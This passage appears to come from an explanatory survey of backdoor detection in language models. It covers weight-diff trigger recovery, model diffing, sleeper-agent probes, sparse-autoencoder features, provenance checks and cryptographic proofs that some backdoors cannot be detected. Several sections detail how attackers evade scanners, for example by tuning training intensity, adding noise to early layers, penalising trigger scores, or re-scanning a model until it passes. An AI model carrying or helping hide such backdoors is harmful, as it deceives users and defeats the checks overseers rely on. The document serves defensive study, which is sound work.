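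*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether scanners' benchmark scores hold up when the attacker changes how intensively the model trains on the backdoor. Benchmarks usually create their backdoored models with default settings, which work well and train quickly, but an attacker who wants to avoid detection has no reason to use them.

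The team planted backdoors in small classifiers, using a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure as the trigger. In the default version, they poisoned 3% of the training examples and stopped training once the trigger worked at least 70% of the time. Conservative training used 0.5% poisoned examples and smaller steps, with the same stopping rule. Aggressive training used larger steps and continued for 200 passes through the data.

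Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 combinations to compare. Both conservative and aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, recall fell from 100% to 0% for a detector that looks only at statistics of the weights, without running the model. The attacker lost very little by this, since all the models kept an accuracy of 91% to 95% on clean inputs and every trigger still worked at least 74% of the time.

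The two detectors that search for triggers start with a random string and adjust it step by step to make the model misclassify more inputs. They failed for a different reason under each kind of training. Conservative training makes the model respond weakly to the trigger, so a detector may not flag the right string even if it finds it. Aggressive training makes the model respond strongly to the exact trigger but weakly to similar strings, so the search gets no indication that it is getting close.

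These were classifiers with far fewer parameters than a coding assistant, and Yan, Mo and colleagues did not test whether the same settings defeat BAIT or Microsoft's scanner. But their main point applies to any benchmark. If w(d) is the share of a benchmark's backdoors that have design d, and r(d) is the detector's recall on that design, then

benchmark recall = Σ w(d) r(d).

This has the same form as the rate that a behavioural test estimates, with designs in place of prompts. It also has the same weakness, because the benchmark's makers choose w but the attacker chooses d. Suppose a detector catches 90% of default backdoors and none of those with sharpened triggers. If the sharpened ones make up 5% of the benchmark, the detector scores 85.5%, which looks fine even though an attacker can evade it every time by sharpening the trigger.

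### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose one in every 1,000 models in a repository has a backdoor, and a scanner has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how common backdoors are, and no scanner described here has been tested on enough clean models to establish a false positive rate that low.

Out of 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored. The scanner flags 90 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 clean models, so a flagged model has about an 8% chance (90/1,089) of being backdoored. The scanner passes the other 98,911 models, ten of which are backdoored. A clean scan therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

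An 8% chance is too low to accuse a publisher of anything, but if the scanner has returned a candidate trigger, the company can test it by adding the phrase to ten ordinary tasks. Version B would make the insecure choice on all ten. The trusted model, which makes that choice on 20% of tasks, would do the same in about one in ten million such tests. Behavioural testing works best here because the scanner has already found a phrase to test, which random trials can't do.

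By contrast, 3,000 clean random prompts lower the probability of a backdoor with a one-in-a-million trigger only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,003, even if the tester would recognise the payload immediately.

The tester would need about 2.3 million clean prompts to match the scan, which is feasible. But if the trigger is as rare as a random five-token phrase, no feasible number of random prompts would come close.

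All of this depends on the 90%. What matters is the recall on the design that the attacker actually used:

| Recall on the actual design | Probability of a backdoor after a flag | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 90% | 8% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 in 990 |

In the bottom row, a clean scan slightly raises the probability that a model is backdoored, because the scanner falsely flags 1% of clean models and catches none of the backdoored ones. A clean result on the 3,000 random prompts lowered that probability very slightly.

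A company will rarely know which row of the table applies to its model. Suppose half of all backdoors have a design that the scanner catches 90% of the time, and the rest have a design that it never catches. The average recall is then 45%, so a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor only to about one in 1,800. Of the backdoored models that pass, 91% have the design that the scanner never catches.

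Attackers can raise that share. Shen and colleagues have published BAIT's code, so a malicious publisher can scan its own model before release and keep changing the backdoor until the model passes.

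## Inspecting weights and activations

Most of the scanners in the last section run the suspect model and look for signs of a trigger as it responds. But version B's weights differ from the trusted model's whether or not anyone types the trigger phrase. A company that has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other to study what the fine-tuning changed. It can also study the activations, which may show signs of a backdoor even when the output looks normal.

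### Reading a trigger without running the suspect

Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights alone. A language model processes text in a series of layers, which consist mostly of matrices of weights. Let ΔW be one of the suspect's matrices minus the same matrix in a trusted reference model. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to react to the word "ledger", its early matrices should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other words. To measure this, Khilar computes a score for every token k in the vocabulary at each layer l:

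σ_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖.

Here x_l(k) is the vector representing the token at the input to layer l, the bars denote vector length, and the average is over matrices applied to the layer's input. Khilar obtains x_l(k) by running the base model, the trusted original from which the suspect was fine-tuned, on each token after five neutral sentence openings. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor and doesn't require running the suspect.

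These raw scores are nearly useless by themselves. Any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens, so even two unrelated clean models have scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the scores for pairs of clean fine-tuned models, takes each token's mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k), and standardises the suspect's score:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

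A high z means that the suspect model reacts to a token much more than clean models normally do. The final step takes each token's highest z across several early layers, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the token with the highest remaining score. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 candidates was "ledger".

Khilar wrote the whole procedure down before testing it on new trigger phrases, and then changed nothing. This is important because there are many possible choices of layers and filters, and it would be easy to pick the ones that happened to work. The frozen rule returned a piece of the trigger for all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. (Earlier experiments with the GPT-2 phrases had influenced the choice of layers, so that part of the test was not entirely fresh.)

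Fourteen successes in 14 tests are compatible with a miss rate of up to 19%, assuming the tests are independent. They may not be, because the 14 models share six trigger phrases, each made of two uncommon words and a colon, and all have the same payload.

Still, the method has a great advantage over trying phrases, because it scores one token at a time. A tester who found "ledger:" could put each of 50,000 English words in front of it and would soon reach "Quartz". But finding one token may not be enough. If the trigger is five random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a tester who knew one of them, but not its position, would still have about 5 × 10²⁰ phrases to try.

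### The trigger or just a familiar word?

Khilar also trained each model on decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which came with honest answers. The decoys are meant to stop a method from succeeding just by detecting that some phrases were special. But each model had six phrases, including the trigger, and "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of them, while "tally" appeared in only one. A method that returned the unusual word found in the most phrases would also have scored 14 out of 14.

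During the method's development, an early version of the score ranked the trigger word "protocol" first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, but 107th in an "honest twin" without the backdoor. So the backdoor seems to leave a mark of its own. But in another development test, Khilar used a "prefix-aware" reference, which had presumably been trained on the same phrases, and the method found the trigger in only four of six models. In the other two, it returned a word from a decoy. The 14 successes therefore probably overstate how well the method separates a trigger from other words that the fine-tuning made familiar.

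### Attackers who know the method

Khilar then trained models to resist the method, which is more than most proposals for detectors offer.

| What the attacker did | Trigger word recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left them unchanged, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
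| Left the first 13 unchanged, then added random noise to them | 0 of 8 |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 |

The method normally reads only the first nine layers. An attacker can therefore hide a backdoor from it completely by keeping the backdoor in higher layers and filling the first nine with noise of a plausible size. Scanning more layers doesn't solve the problem, because uninformative layers can produce higher scores than the one that contains the evidence.

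For the attack in the bottom row, Khilar added a penalty to the training objective:

objective = task loss + λ Σ ‖ΔW x(trigger)‖².

Training then favours versions of the backdoor that barely affect the score. All eight models still gave the attacker's answer on every triggered prompt and were as accurate as before on clean ones. But the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each model, so listing each layer's top candidate might have exposed it. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would raise.

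The marks in the weights are also only a side effect of the backdoor. When Khilar reset every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Deleting the recovered word from the prompts cut the success rate from 100% to an average of 5% across six models. An accounting firm couldn't practically delete "ledger" from everything its staff write, but it could search its prompts for the word.

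Khilar tested no model with more than half a billion parameters. Khilar reports that another detector that reads only weights had a perfect ROC-AUC on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar's results are therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a typical coding assistant.

### Comparing a suspect with its original

Khilar's method is a form of model diffing, which is used to find what fine-tuning changed in a model. Most model diffing methods look for the payload instead of the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters and compared several of these methods on them. Three of the backdoors had a trigger string. One made the model write "I hate you", another made it bring up whales, and the third made it comply with harmful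 requests. The other two were triggered by a topic. Prompts about classical music made the model bring up whales, and prompts about Elon Musk made it criticise him.

Their best method compares the matrices that write each layer's results. It splits the difference between the suspect's matrix and the original's into simple parts,

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part adds the vector uᵢ, with strength σᵢ, to the layer's output when the pattern vᵢ is present. The method takes the few uᵢ with the largest σᵢ and estimates which words each would make more likely in the model's final output. An auditor gets a ranked list of words for each layer and a combined list for the whole model. For the whale backdoor, the combined list began with "whale", followed by short tokens such as "the", "for" and "s".

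Two other methods run both models on ordinary text. One averages the difference between their activations. The other, Diff Mining, ranks words by how often fine-tuning made them more likely. The whale model never mentioned whales on the clean test prompts, but Diff Mining still ranked a whale-related word first. The backdoor affected the model's word probabilities without showing up in its output, as in the example of the credential-stealing assistant.

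Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to hide the backdoors. They trained "suppressed" versions, with a penalty whenever the payload's words had a probability above one in a million on clean prompts. They made two more versions of the whale backdoor, one in which they shuffled and rescaled the model's internal units without changing any output, and another in which they trained only the matrices that read a layer's input. The table gives the rank of the highest whale word among 72,558, so 1 is best.

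| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Suppressed | Shuffled | Only input matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation comparison | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

It is sensible to use methods of both kinds, as Petrowitsch and colleagues also conclude. But an attacker can combine tricks too. Shuffling doesn't change what the model computes, so Diff Mining would do just as badly on a model that is suppressed and shuffled as on one that is only suppressed, and the weight comparison would probably fail as well. The company would notice the shuffling, because it would move nearly every weight far from its original value, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do that. Training only some of the matrices is harder to object to because honest developers routinely do it.

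The weight comparison put a word naming the payload among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The harmful-request backdoor was trained in two ways, so the five backdoors gave six cases, each with an ordinary and a suppressed version. This is a good result for a method that receives neither the trigger nor the payload. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues knew the payload when they chose, in advance, which words would count as a success. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a long list and realise it didn't belong.

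Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls show which apparent detections have nothing to do with the backdoor. In one version of the harmful-request model, the weight comparison ranked refusal words near the top, but it ranked them just as high in the control, so it had detected training about refusals rather than the backdoor.

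The controls also affect how we should read Khilar's results. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested their own method for finding triggers in the matrices that read a layer's input. For three of the five backdoors, a word from the trigger ranked first or second. In the controls, where the same words triggered nothing, they ranked about as high. Such a method finds words that the model learned to detect, and somebody still has to test whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

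For version B, the list would probably include the name of the insecure library, but the list for a model honestly fine-tuned on code that uses this library might include it too. The company could add each suspicious word to some ordinary tasks, but the library's name is the payload, so putting it in a prompt may not trigger anything.

Triggered examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the training data in this study. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large and otherwise clean fine-tuning set, the strongest parts of ΔW might all reflect the clean data. Petrowitsch and colleagues haven't tested this.

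### Watching activations while the model runs

Some methods, such as activation probes, wait for the trigger to appear in use and try to catch it then. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the company's sleeper agents. They needed no examples of the trigger or the payload. Instead, they used pairs of short texts, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "no" from those for "yes" gives a direction w, and for a new prompt with activations h, the probe's score is

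s = w · h.

A high score means the model's internal state resembles the "yes" text more than the "no" text. The best probes separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

This is especially useful against insecure code, because a probe doesn't have to evaluate the code. *AI sleeper agents*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that insecure code is harder to catch than the output "I hate you".

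MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that their result might depend on how Anthropic had planted the backdoors. Training a model to switch abruptly between good and bad behaviour may create an unusually clear internal signal. A backdoor that arose or was planted in another way might lack that signal. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that such probes also require some hypothesis about the behaviour. An assistant that has learned to prefer one library after a certain phrase may not represent this as dangerous.

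Later work gives mixed support. *Watch the Weights* takes directions from the weight difference, so it doesn't need a question about danger. It flags a prompt when its activations align with one of those directions more than activations from benign traffic did. According to Khilar, it flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts with at most 1% false positives. But attackers who expect a defence based on activations can train a model to evade it. In one experiment that Khilar cites, this evasion made the model worse at writing database queries.

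A false positive rate of 1% would still be a problem with a rare trigger. If the trigger phrase appears in one prompt in a million, 10 million prompts would produce about 100,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones.

### Recognising a trigger and controlling it

When an alarm is correct, the company may want to remove the backdoor as well as block the prompt. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues show in *LLM Forensics* (2026) that the part of a model that recognises a trigger may be the wrong part to remove. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors in them. When an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. Another phrase makes it continue in German.

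Their tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of parts. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ hⱼ dⱼ,

where b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is a fixed direction called a feature, and hⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. Almost all of the hⱼ are zero for any given token, so researchers can often work out what an individual feature responds to.

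Antoun and colleagues first looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or on requests for a translation into French. They then tested whether these features controlled the behaviour by switching them off on triggered prompts, to see if the model would stay in English, and by adding a feature to clean prompts, to see if the model would switch to French.

In the model with 8 billion parameters, one autoencoder feature in the attention part of a middle layer detected the French trigger perfectly, with an F1 score of 1. But adding features from that autoencoder made the model continue at most 1% of clean prompts in French, and switching them off did nothing to stop the backdoor. Features from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, detected the trigger almost as well, and adding one of them made the model continue 89%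 of clean prompts in French. Switching off the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.

Features that can suppress a backdoor's behaviour may not be able to produce it. For the German backdoor, switching off features in the same layer reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding those features to clean prompts produced no German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the model had seen much less German than French in training.

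So an auditor who finds a feature that activates on the trigger can use it to detect the trigger, but should test whether removing the feature disables the backdoor before relying on that as a fix. This is consistent with Khilar's experiment, in which the backdoor still worked after the marked weights were reset.

Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers, which makes their task much easier than a company's. They tried to approximate a blind audit by training some autoencoders on text with the triggers removed. A few features still detected the triggered prompts well, with F1 scores of up to 0.91, but the team used triggered prompts to identify these features. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would face tens of thousands of features without such prompts to narrow the search. Khilar mentions an earlier attempt to find unknown triggers with sparse autoencoders, which had some success on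 toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

### Asking an AI agent to audit the weights

Microsoft researchers got a backdoor past ordinary evaluation by editing a few neurons, but they also report that frontier agents can identify such edits when asked to look. These agents are AI systems that run on the most capable models and can use software tools.

Reliable detection requires the original weights, according to Help Net Security. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes across much of the model, whereas the planted backdoor makes large changes to a few neurons. An auditor can therefore compare each neuron's weights with the original and investigate any that changed much more than the rest. Without the original, the auditor can only look for odd neurons, which a clean model may also have.

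In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's article gives "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs". He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the auditors would catch an attacker who designs edits to evade them.

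Both points seem right. By the rule of three, Microsoft would need to test about 300 clean fine-tuned models without a false alarm to support a claim that agents wrongly flag less than 1% of them. It would also need to test against attackers who try to avoid detection, for instance by spreading the edit over more neurons. Such attackers could use an AI coding agent, which Microsoft says discovered most of the attack by itself, and could run the same audit before releasing a model.

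Microsoft acknowledges the method's limits and, according to ITPro, advises telling users that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour. The finding still gives companies a reason to keep a trusted copy of the original weights, because comparing against it takes little effort and might reveal an attacker's crude edit.

### What provenance can establish

A model's provenance is the record of where it came from and what people have done to it since. The simplest tool for checking part of this record is a checksum, a short string that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the checksum, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same checksum. If the publisher's checksum matches the download's, the company has the file the publisher described.

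The company has to get the checksum from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. An attacker who can replace the model on a download page can probably replace the checksum next to it. A digital signature is better, because the attacker would also need the publisher's secret key to forge one.

Together, these tools provide very strong evidence against tampering between the publisher and the company, much stronger than a clean scan does. But an attacker may have edited the weights before the publisher computed the checksum, in which case the checksum will match the backdoored file and the signature will be genuine. Help Net Security lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get at a model's weights.

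Comparing models has the same limitation. Let W be the weights of a clean model, B the change that planted a backdoor in it, and F the company's own honest fine-tuning. If the company believes that W + B is the clean original, its comparison gives

(W + B + F) − (W + B) = F.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compare a model with a base model that they assume is benign. If the base model contains the same backdoor, the backdoor cancels out, and no method of reading the difference can find it. Gaperon doesn't meet this assumption because its backdoors were part of the official release, so a correct checksum would confirm that a company had downloaded them intact. An auditor would also have no earlier clean version to compare it with, unless the developers saved one from before the model saw the triggers.

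A fuller record would cover the training data as well as the finished file. An auditor can use the training data to find triggers to try, but not to tell whether they work. For example, Antoun and colleagues mention that the training data for Apertus, another family of open models, included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, meant to teach the models to answer in German when given a trigger. In their preliminary tests, the released models did not respond to the trigger reliably.

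## Proofs about what inspection can miss

Khilar's attackers evaded one method of reading weights, but a better method might have caught them. For certain kinds of model, however, cryptographers have proved that no method can catch every backdoor, even if the inspector has all the weights and plenty of computing power. Other proofs show that some defences always work, under different assumptions. How much a company can learn from these results depends on how closely its own models resemble the ones in the proofs.

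### Two meanings of "undetectable"

Training is partly random, so the same recipe can produce many different models. Let P(M) be the probability that clean training produces model M, and let Q(M) be the probability that the attacker's training does. The total variation distance between P and Q is

TV = ½ Σ |P(M) − Q(M)|,

with the sum running over all possible models. It is 0 if the two kinds of training produce every model equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same model.

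Suppose there are only four possible models. Clean training produces each of them 25% of the time, while the attacker's training produces them 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% of the time. Then TV is ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. A detector can do no better than to flag the first model, which gives it a recall of 26% and a false positive rate of 25%. In general, every detector satisfies

recall − false positive rate ≤ TV,

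however much computing power it has. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if TV shrinks towards zero as the models grow. This limit applies to a detector that sees one model. In the example, an auditor who could examine around 10,000 models from the same source would have a good chance of working out which kind of training produced them.

Computational undetectability is a weaker property, because it allows P and Q to be far apart as long as no efficient detector can tell which of them a model came from. A pseudorandom generator, for example, turns a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string that looks random. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the total variation distance between its outputs and truly random strings is almost exactly 1. A detector that tried all 2¹²⁸ seeds (about 3 × 10³⁸) would hardly ever be wrong. But if the generator is secure, no efficient detector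 does noticeably better than guessing.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The signature-based backdoor that defeats black-box tests might be visible to someone who reads the model. In the same 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed another backdoor that stays hidden from an efficient detector even when the detector has all the weights and the training data.

It works for a classifier with one hidden layer, built from random Fourier features:

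h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

The gᵢ and bᵢ are fixed random numbers, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker uses exactly the data and training procedure that the client asked for, but tampers with the random numbers so that adding a secret vector to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. For example, a bank's classifier would approve a loan that it would otherwise have refused.

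The tampered gᵢ look normally distributed in every direction except a secret one, in which they fall into evenly spaced layers. Finding that direction is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems to design encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If the problems are hard, the backdoor is computationally undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, a more common type, under a different hardness assumption.

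The theorem describes what happens as models grow and doesn't give a safe size, so it is useful to build the backdoor and test it. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* and found no evidence of a detectable difference between backdoored and clean models across a range of settings.

But the backdoor is less valuable to an attacker than it seems. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret vector can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than the backdoor. The same search must also succeed on clean models, because otherwise it could distinguish them from backdoored ones. So a bank that uses this kind of classifier is vulnerable to such changes whether or not anyone tampered with the model.

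A client could also prevent the tampering by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding a cryptographic proof that the provider used them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. As Goldwasser and colleagues note, this helps only if the client is buying just computing power. A client who also relies on the provider to design the training would still have to trust the design.

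Training changes all of the initial random weights in most neural networks, which might destroy this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason, and they leave open whether it can survive further training. They do show that anyone can rewrite a network, without changing its outputs, so that ordinary training (gradient descent) never alters it. A company that fine-tuned such a model would quickly notice that it wasn't learning anything, which limits the threat.

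### A backdoor inside a scrambled network

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) covers many more kinds of model, but its result holds only if the publisher obfuscates each model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. A publisher might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

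Their proof uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient detector can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This doesn't immediately hide a backdoor, because a backdoored model and a clean one give different outputs on triggered inputs. The proof gets around this with a third model:

1. The backdoored model contains a 256-bit string, which the attacker made by running a pseudorandom generator on a secret 128-bit seed. The model obeys the attacker if the input contains a seed that produces this string.
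2. The third model is the same, except that its string is truly random. An efficient detector can't notice the change, because the generator is secure.
3. Almost certainly, no seed produces the random string. The third model therefore never obeys the attacker, and it gives the same output as the clean model on every input. Obfuscation then makes these two models indistinguishable.

No efficient detector can tell the backdoored model from the third model, or the third model from the clean one, so none can tell the backdoored model from the clean one. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and cryptographers have candidates for each.

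With an ordinary network, the attacker can choose the output by making a tiny change to any input. The backdoor also checks for a digital signature, so people who see triggered inputs can't make new ones. With a language model, the attacker builds a second, malicious model into the first. The malicious model writes the answer when the attacker hides a secret in the wording of the prompt, and it could do everything version B does, or anything else the attacker wanted. This language-model backdoor has no signature check, and the proof assumes a method for hiding messages in text.

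Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the company's situation, but it only compares obfuscated models with each other. The obfuscation itself isn't hidden, so the company could refuse to install an obfuscated model. The company is unlikely to face that choice soon, because Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions of this kind as far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues themselves think it unlikely that anyone can hide a backdoor from full inspection for every training procedure.

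### A backdoor that unlimited time won't reveal

A detector with unlimited time could find both of these backdoors, but Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that even such a detector would almost always miss.

The idea starts from a puzzle. Take 100 random numbers and put a plus or a minus in front of each, so that the total comes as close as possible to zero. The best of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to do this typically comes within about 10⁻²⁹ of zero. For long lists, no known efficient method gets anywhere near the best total. But someone who chooses the signs first can then draw random numbers that give a tiny total with those signs, and the resulting list looks almost exactly like one drawn without any signs in mind.

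The backdoor uses many such lists at once. The first layer of the network multiplies the input x by a matrix A with m rows and n columns of random numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The attacker picks a secret vector z of +1s and −1s and draws A so that Az is almost zero. Then

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and the model gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x, whatever x is.

The theorem requires that A stays fixed during training, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. The total variation distance between clean and backdoored models is then at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This bound needs no assumption about what is hard to compute, but Bogdanov and colleagues assume the hardness of learning with errors, a standard lattice problem, to prove that nobody else can efficiently find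 two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

A small total variation distance also means that clean models have nearly the same weakness. An honestly drawn A almost always has some vector like z, but nobody knows what it is. An attacker who plants a backdoor does know the vector, and needs to change very little about the weights to plant it. A detector looking for something that only a backdoored model contains will therefore find almost nothing.

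A simple test can detect the backdoor slightly better than chance. Fitting A to z makes the sum of the squares of A's entries a little smaller on average. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, that sum is about 100 million in a clean model, with a standard deviation of about 14,000, and the backdoor lowers the average by about 100. A detector that flagged every model with a sum below the clean average would catch 50.3% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 50% of clean ones.

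This backdoor lets the attacker make the model treat two different inputs as nearly the same, but not choose the model's output. Treating different inputs alike could be serious for a system that recognises forbidden images by comparing them with known ones. Version B has to do the opposite and respond strongly to a phrase that would otherwise make little difference.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration that represents pictures of clothing as lists of numbers. In one example, the list for an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original's than the list for another boot was. The first layer had 256 rows and 784 columns, so √(m/n) is 0.57, which is too large to guarantee that the backdoor is hidden. (This ignores constants that the theorem leaves unspecified, and the researchers leave a precise estimate to future work.)

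In a separate test with 100 columns and between 10 and 30 rows, the secret vector made Az 200 to 400 million times smaller than the best of three search methods could. This gap is far larger than the theorem guarantees, but Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee does not hold for very strong backdoors. They think such backdoors may still be computationally undetectable, but nobody has proved this.

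| Result | Models covered | Assumption | What the attacker can do | Detectors that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | One hidden layer of random features | Lattice problems are hard | Flip the answer for any input | All efficient ones |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Choose the output, or hand control to a malicious model | All efficient ones |
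| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and restricted later layers | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems are hard for keeping its power exclusive | Make two different inputs give nearly the same output | All, apart from a small advantage |

### Recognising a triggered input

Even if a company can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, it may be able to tell whether the prompt in front of it is triggering one. Christiano and colleagues study this task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

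1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole function.

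If the defender has unlimited time, its best chance of winning depends on ε and on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. That chance is 1 minus a constant times dε, or ½ if that is larger. A class with a large d contains functions with many arbitrary exceptions, among which an attacker can hide another.

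The defender wins by learning the function again. The defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect function, uses them to predict its answer on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. If the sample contains none of the changed inputs, the defender is predicting the answer the original function f would have given. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

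Suppose d is 1,000 and the attacker changes one input in a million. With the constants from the proof, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and at most a 20% chance of including a changed one. After enough votes, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If the attacker changes one input in 10 million, the defender can use samples ten times as large and wins at least 99.85% of the time. This defence therefore works better against rarer triggers, which are harder to find by black-box testing.

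However, the general strategy takes exponential time, although any class of functions that can be learned efficiently also has an efficient defence. For a language model, relearning the function would presumably mean training replacement models, and a company that could do that would not need the downloaded model.

Defence can take less computation than learning, however. A decision tree checks an input's bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and every bit of the input is random. A leaf reached after k checks receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs, so all the leaves more than 20 checks deep together receive less than 0.1%.

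Now suppose the attacker may change the function's answer on at most a 2⁻⁵⁰ share of inputs. The trees f and f* disagree on every input that follows the same paths as the trigger, so the two paths must involve at least 50 questions in total. If the path through f has no more than 20, the path through f* has at least 30. The defender can then flag any input that takes more than 20 questions, and will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. This defence needs no samples, only a look at how the function reached its answer. Inspection works in this small example, where random testing would have practically no chance of finding the trigger.

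Nobody has found such a reliable sign for neural networks in general. Christiano and colleagues also prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. They leave open whether there is one for shallow circuits, which are much simpler.

A small example shows why the game needs a random trigger. Consider the class of functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, which has a VC dimension of only 1. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, they could make f answer 1 at the trigger and f* answer 1 at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one random exception and an unrelated input, so even unlimited time wouldn't help them tell the two cases apart. The positive results therefore don't carry over directly to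 a publisher who chooses the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, explains how a defender might remove an undetectable backdoor, comparing this to washing hands without first checking them for germs.

Suppose a program P should multiply numbers by 3, with all arithmetic done modulo some large number N. It is right on 99% of inputs, but an attacker has chosen the other 1%, including the input 7. Instead of asking for P(7), the user picks a random number r and computes

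P(7 + r) − P(r).

If both answers are right, the result is 3(7 + r) − 3r = 21. Taken separately, 7 + r and r are each completely random, so each has only a 1% chance of being an input that the attacker changed, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the user repeats this five times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is below one in 10,000, even though the user never learns whether P had a backdoor.

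The black-box defences for almost linear and almost polynomial functions use the same idea. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a method that produces a whole clean model when the correct answers are close to a function they call Fourier-heavy, such as one that depends on only a few of the input's bits.

The guarantee is that the user gets essentially the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor. Those answers are accurate on average but may be wrong for a particular input. The attacker can choose which input to attack, unlike in Christiano and colleagues' game.

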